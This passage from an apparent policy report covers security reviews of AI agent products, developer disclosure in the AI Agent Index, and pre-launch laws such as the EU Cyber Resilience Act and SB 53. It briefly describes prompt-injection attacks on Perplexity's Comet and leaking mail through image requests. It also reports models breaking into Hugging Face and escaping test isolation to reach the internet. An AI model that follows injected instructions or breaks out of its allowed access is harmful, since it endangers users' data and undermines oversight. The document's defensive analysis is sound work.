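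Pre-approved patterns reduce work for both product teams and reviewers. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* argues for ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with a simple call from their code, so they don't have to become security experts. *SoK* (2026), a paper on attacks on agents, recommends lists of approved connections to other services. It also recommends keeping human approval for sensitive actions until attack tests give good enough results.

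This remedy has the best technical evidence. Narisetty and colleagues found that restrictions enforced outside the model stopped most attacks, although they tested only one small model. In Lyu and colleagues' survey of people who build agents, 80.8% of respondents rated enforcing the most important limits outside the model's instructions as effective, but the survey collected opinions and did not measure effectiveness. Neither result shows that pre-approved patterns make reviews faster or lead more teams to use safe designs.

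Approval also has to cover combinations of tools, such as reading mail and browsing the web. One IBM developer's team prevented its agent from using a confidential sales database together with Google Search. A company could publish a list of forbidden pairs along with its list of approved tools.

Matching the depth of a review to the agent's access could shorten the queue. Suppose a company has 80 agentic products that each release a new version every month, or 960 releases a year. A security team that runs two review sessions a week, or about 100 a year, can cover only one release in ten. But if only one release in ten changes an agent's tools, permissions, memory, instructions or model, the team can review all 96 of those releases. The rest would get automatic tests and a check that none of those things had changed.

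Several of the Dutch organisations already prioritised high-risk applications, but the study did not test whether their choices were right. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests looked low-risk until the models reached the internet, which shows how this approach could fail. A company should therefore base the depth of a review on both the agent's intended use and what it can do if its isolation fails.

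Automated first drafts could save time at the start of a session, but Adamov and colleagues did not measure how long a team would take to check them. The Dutch interviewees mostly avoided threat modeling tools during sessions because the tools required too much detail and an expert had to interpret their output. A shorter draft that links each threat to a specific agent tool and a proposed test would probably be more useful than a complete list.

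These remedies also suggest a compromise between persuasion and mandates. A company could require a named person to decide whether any agent may access private data or change something important, and let each team choose how to analyse the threats. Product teams would keep the flexibility that the Dutch interviewees valued, but a product owner who set the findings aside would have to put their name to that choice.

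## What companies disclose and what the law requires before launch

When a product manager signs off on a risk, people outside the company rarely see the record. They have to rely on what the company publishes, which for most agents is very little.

### What the 2025 AI Agent Index found

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* what developers of 30 agentic products had made public by the end of 2025. They used language models to find 95 candidates, then chose among them by hand. Each product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things through tools and handle varied tasks. It also had to be publicly available, suitable for general work and usable without programming skills. In addition, either the product had to attract wide public interest, or its developer had to be worth at least $1 billion or take part in certain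 industry safety efforts. The 30 products were 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. They relied on public information and did not run safety tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

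The researchers found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of these empty fields, 135 were about safety, although only eight of the 45 types of field covered it. More than half of the safety fields were therefore empty.

| What the developer had published | Products, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way for outsiders to report security flaws | 18 |
| A reference to a general AI safety framework | 15 |
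| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| Use of a sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

The four products with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so the actual number may be lower than four.

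### What an empty field means

An empty field doesn't prove that a company skipped a review. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm the absence. They also warn that the index may miss internal evaluations. A company has good reason to keep a detailed threat model private, because its list of accepted risks would help an attacker.

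HubSpot discloses that a firm called PacketLabs did penetration testing on Breeze, its platform for building business agents, but it doesn't disclose the methods or results. Customers therefore can't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection or only looked for ordinary website flaws.

Publishing more doesn't guarantee a safer product. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields, and Manus had information in just one, yet both were among the eight products with known incidents or reported security concerns. Well-known products probably attract more researchers, so these reports don't show which product is more dangerous.

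Disclosure gaps matter most when an agent has a lot of freedom. Once a user starts a task, Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries it out without stopping for approval. Perplexity had published research on resisting prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety results or outside testing for Comet itself. In 2025, security researchers showed that instructions on a web page could control Comet and that a crafted web address could extract data from connected services. Perplexity may have considered both threats before launch, but users can't tell from its public documents.

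### Little change since the first index

Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, had carried out a similar survey a year earlier.

| Public information about | End of 2024, 67 systems | End of 2025, 30 products |
|---|---|---|
| A safety policy or framework | 13 (19%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety tests | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
| Safety tests by outsiders | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

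The share of products with internal test results more than doubled, but the number stayed at five, because the second index covered fewer products, most of them from larger companies. The first index also included 18 academic projects. Leaving those out would raise the 2024 figure for internal tests to at most 5 in 49, or 10%. The two surveys also asked for slightly different information, so they can't establish a trend. In both, developers published general policies more readily than test results.

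### What leading developers say they do

The leading developers publish several kinds of document about their agents, and only some of them help a reader judge a particular product.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent reports tests covering compliance with the company's usage policies, attempts to bypass restrictions, false statements, fairness, help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking ability and autonomy. OpenAI also says the agent works in a virtual computer with limited network access, asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout, and signs its web requests so that sites can confirm where they came from.

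Some of the tests in the card are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer. But a threat model depends on the tools, data and users of one product. A capability evaluation might show that the mail assistant's model is poor at hacking, which would be reassuring about some dangers. The assistant could still leak private mail through an image request, which takes no hacking skill. The team can learn this only by examining how the application displays messages.

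The two kinds of work can inform each other. A team that reads about the Slack token in Claude Opus 4.6's system card could add stray credentials to its own threat model, but only the team knows which credentials are on its servers.

Most of the indexed products run on another company's model, usually from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers and regulators. With HubSpot's Breeze, for example, OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the platform, and the customer decides what the agent may do and whether it needs approval. Each could carefully review its own part without anyone examining the complete agent.

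Developers also publish accounts of particular defences, such as OpenAI's Lockdown Mode and Meta's Rule of Two. These accounts help other teams by explaining a design choice and some of its limits, but they don't show which other threats the company considered or which risks it accepted.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct describes how its own models should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft puts human control ahead of finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail a task if the only way to complete it is to work around a rule. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used it in training. A product team could test whether an agent follows these requirements, for instance by giving it a task that its permissions prevent it from completing. The code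 doesn't describe what damage the agent could do if it broke them.

Companies may also depart from their published practices under pressure. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report based on internal OpenAI emails. According to that report, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face, and executives called for faster testing.

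### Which rules apply before release

Some laws require a company to analyse a product before selling it, while others mainly require reports after something goes wrong. The table shows where these laws stood in December 2026.

| Rule | Who it covers | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software products and connected devices sold in the EU | Cybersecurity risk assessment, from 11 December 2027 | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents, since 11 September 2026 |
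| US medical device law, section 524B | Makers of connected medical devices | Security documents for the regulator, since March 2023 | Monitoring and repair of flaws |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly large developers of frontier models | Assessment of catastrophic risks, since January 2026 | Incident reports, usually within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Published safety framework, from 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
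| Illinois' SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Safety framework, from the start of 2027 | Yearly outside audits, from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Voluntary standards for internal controls, by 31 January 2027 | Continuing review by an outside auditor and a board committee |

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to a general requirement for threat modeling. Article 13, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces online, requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. A team that wrote its assessment just before launch would therefore not meet the requirement. The manufacturer must also prepare technical documentation before selling the product.

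The Act does not prescribe a method, but the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) advise manufacturers to use a form of threat modeling that suits the product's intended and foreseeable use. For example, a product for critical infrastructure may need to withstand attacks by governments, while the manufacturer of a consumer product can usually assume less capable attackers. The FAQs are non-binding guidance from Commission staff, but they make it hard for a manufacturer to argue that threat modeling is irrelevant.

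The duty applies regardless of the company's revenue or the size of its model, so it can reach a start-up that builds an agent on someone else's model. But it depends on how the company delivers the software. A downloadable app counts as a product, but a stand-alone online service generally doesn't. A remote service counts as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product can't perform one of its functions without it.

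If the mail assistant were a phone app, the assessment would probably have to cover both the app and the company's server that runs the agent's loop. If users could reach the same assistant only through a website, it might fall outside the Act, even though the threats would be almost identical. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) advises companies to assess whether each remote component is necessary for the product's intended function or only an additional cloud feature. Further guidance that the Commission published in July 2026 also separates software products from services that a company only provides remotely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). A model hosted by an outside supplier could still be a difficult case, because the manufacturer did not design it.

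Products on sale before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the design requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. This could matter a great deal for agents, because they often gain tools after launch. A team that gave an existing assistant the ability to make payments would have good reason to check whether the change brought it under the new rules.

The reporting duties started earlier and also apply to older products. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) explains that manufacturers who learn of an exploited vulnerability or severe incident have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. For 15 months, a company may therefore have to report a serious flaw that this Act did not require it to look for before release.

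The EU's AI Act adds separate duties for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or credit decisions. The European Parliament adopted changes to the Act in June 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that these changes mainly gave the EU more time. An ordinary mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, so the Cyber Resilience Act is likely to matter more to its developers.

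### Medical devices

Since March 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers of connected medical devices to include security information when they ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell a device. They must explain how they will find and fix vulnerabilities, list the device's software components, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, recommends threat modeling throughout the design process and asks manufacturers to submit the results.

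This rule gives reviewers more power than most of the others because the FDA can withhold permission to sell the device. The rule would apply to an agent only if the agent were part of a medical device. Software that adjusts an insulin pump would probably qualify, while an assistant that schedules a clinic's appointments probably would not.

### State laws for frontier developers

The three state laws focus on companies that train the most powerful models. Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a large developer has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more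 than $1 billion in damage.

The theft of one user's mail would fall far below that level, so a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without analysing how a mail assistant might leak messages.

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the same $500 million revenue threshold for New York's law and puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state to require them every year.

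Most companies that build agents on another company's model won't be covered by any of the three laws, even if they have many users. The laws place duties on the model's developer, who usually can't see which tools and data each product connects to the model. The company building the agent can see these connections, but the laws don't require it to examine them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. The companies promised stronger internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by an independent board committee. President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce it.

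In December, the companies agreed to deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists three for 31 December: forming an internal safety team, hiring an outside auditor and announcing a timetable for technical controls. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to set minimum standards for those controls, and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring one by signing a contract before anyone had examined a product.

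According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are supposed to prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. That would cover failures like the four in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The companies have also promised to monitor models in "critical areas", but IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) points out that this term is not yet fully defined. An auditor may therefore have trouble deciding whether a company has kept that promise.

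The accord also doesn't settle how auditors should work. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that careful firms need rules to protect them from competitors who do less work for a lower price. The auditor would benefit from such rules, but the concern is reasonable because the company under review chooses and pays the auditor. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, views the accord more favourably, as a positive step towards self-regulation that leaves questions to answer.

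Government testing of models is separate from the accord. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes agreements in May that let the US government test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI so that officials could understand the models' security implications before release. Such tests could reveal dangerous abilities, but they wouldn't replace a review of each product that uses the model.

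Companies may also have to answer for an incident in court. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in, and that Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Lawsuits come too late to prevent the incident, but they could give a company a financial reason to review its next product.

### Whether mandates change practice

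A legal requirement can lead a company to change a product's design, or only to produce a document. Microsoft's internal mandate and the formal updates that Jamil and colleagues heard about suggest that both happen.

The agent index suggests that companies supply the documents their customers ask for. Staufer and colleagues found documented compliance standards for 25 of the 30 products, but internal safety results for only five. Many of these standards cover how a company manages and protects data, so a certificate may reveal little about what an agent does after reading a hostile message. Casper and colleagues chose not to score developers in their own index, partly because they worried the index could encourage superficial disclosure.

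Medical devices ought to provide better evidence, since the US rule has applied for more than three years, but there is still little public evidence on whether it has reduced harm. Counts of reported vulnerabilities would be hard to interpret, because manufacturers now have to look for flaws and list their software components. Hospitals also keep devices for many years, so recent incidents may involve equipment that predates the rule. A useful study would compare similar devices submitted shortly before and after March 2023 and check whether the required analysis changed their designs.

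The EU rule may be easier to satisfy with paperwork alone than the medical device rule. Many manufacturers will be able to assess their own products and keep the documents in case an authority asks for them. For those products, it is possible that nobody outside the company will read the threat model before launch. Under the medical device rule, the documents at least go to someone who can refuse permission to launch, although a manufacturer could still write them after making the main design decisions.

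Auditors and regulators could ask which design decisions changed because of the threat model, when they changed and which test confirmed the result. Such evidence is harder to produce afterwards. For the mail assistant, a dated record that the team stopped it from loading outside images before launch would be better evidence than a certificate. The auditor could then send the assistant a message with an outside image and check that it doesn't load.
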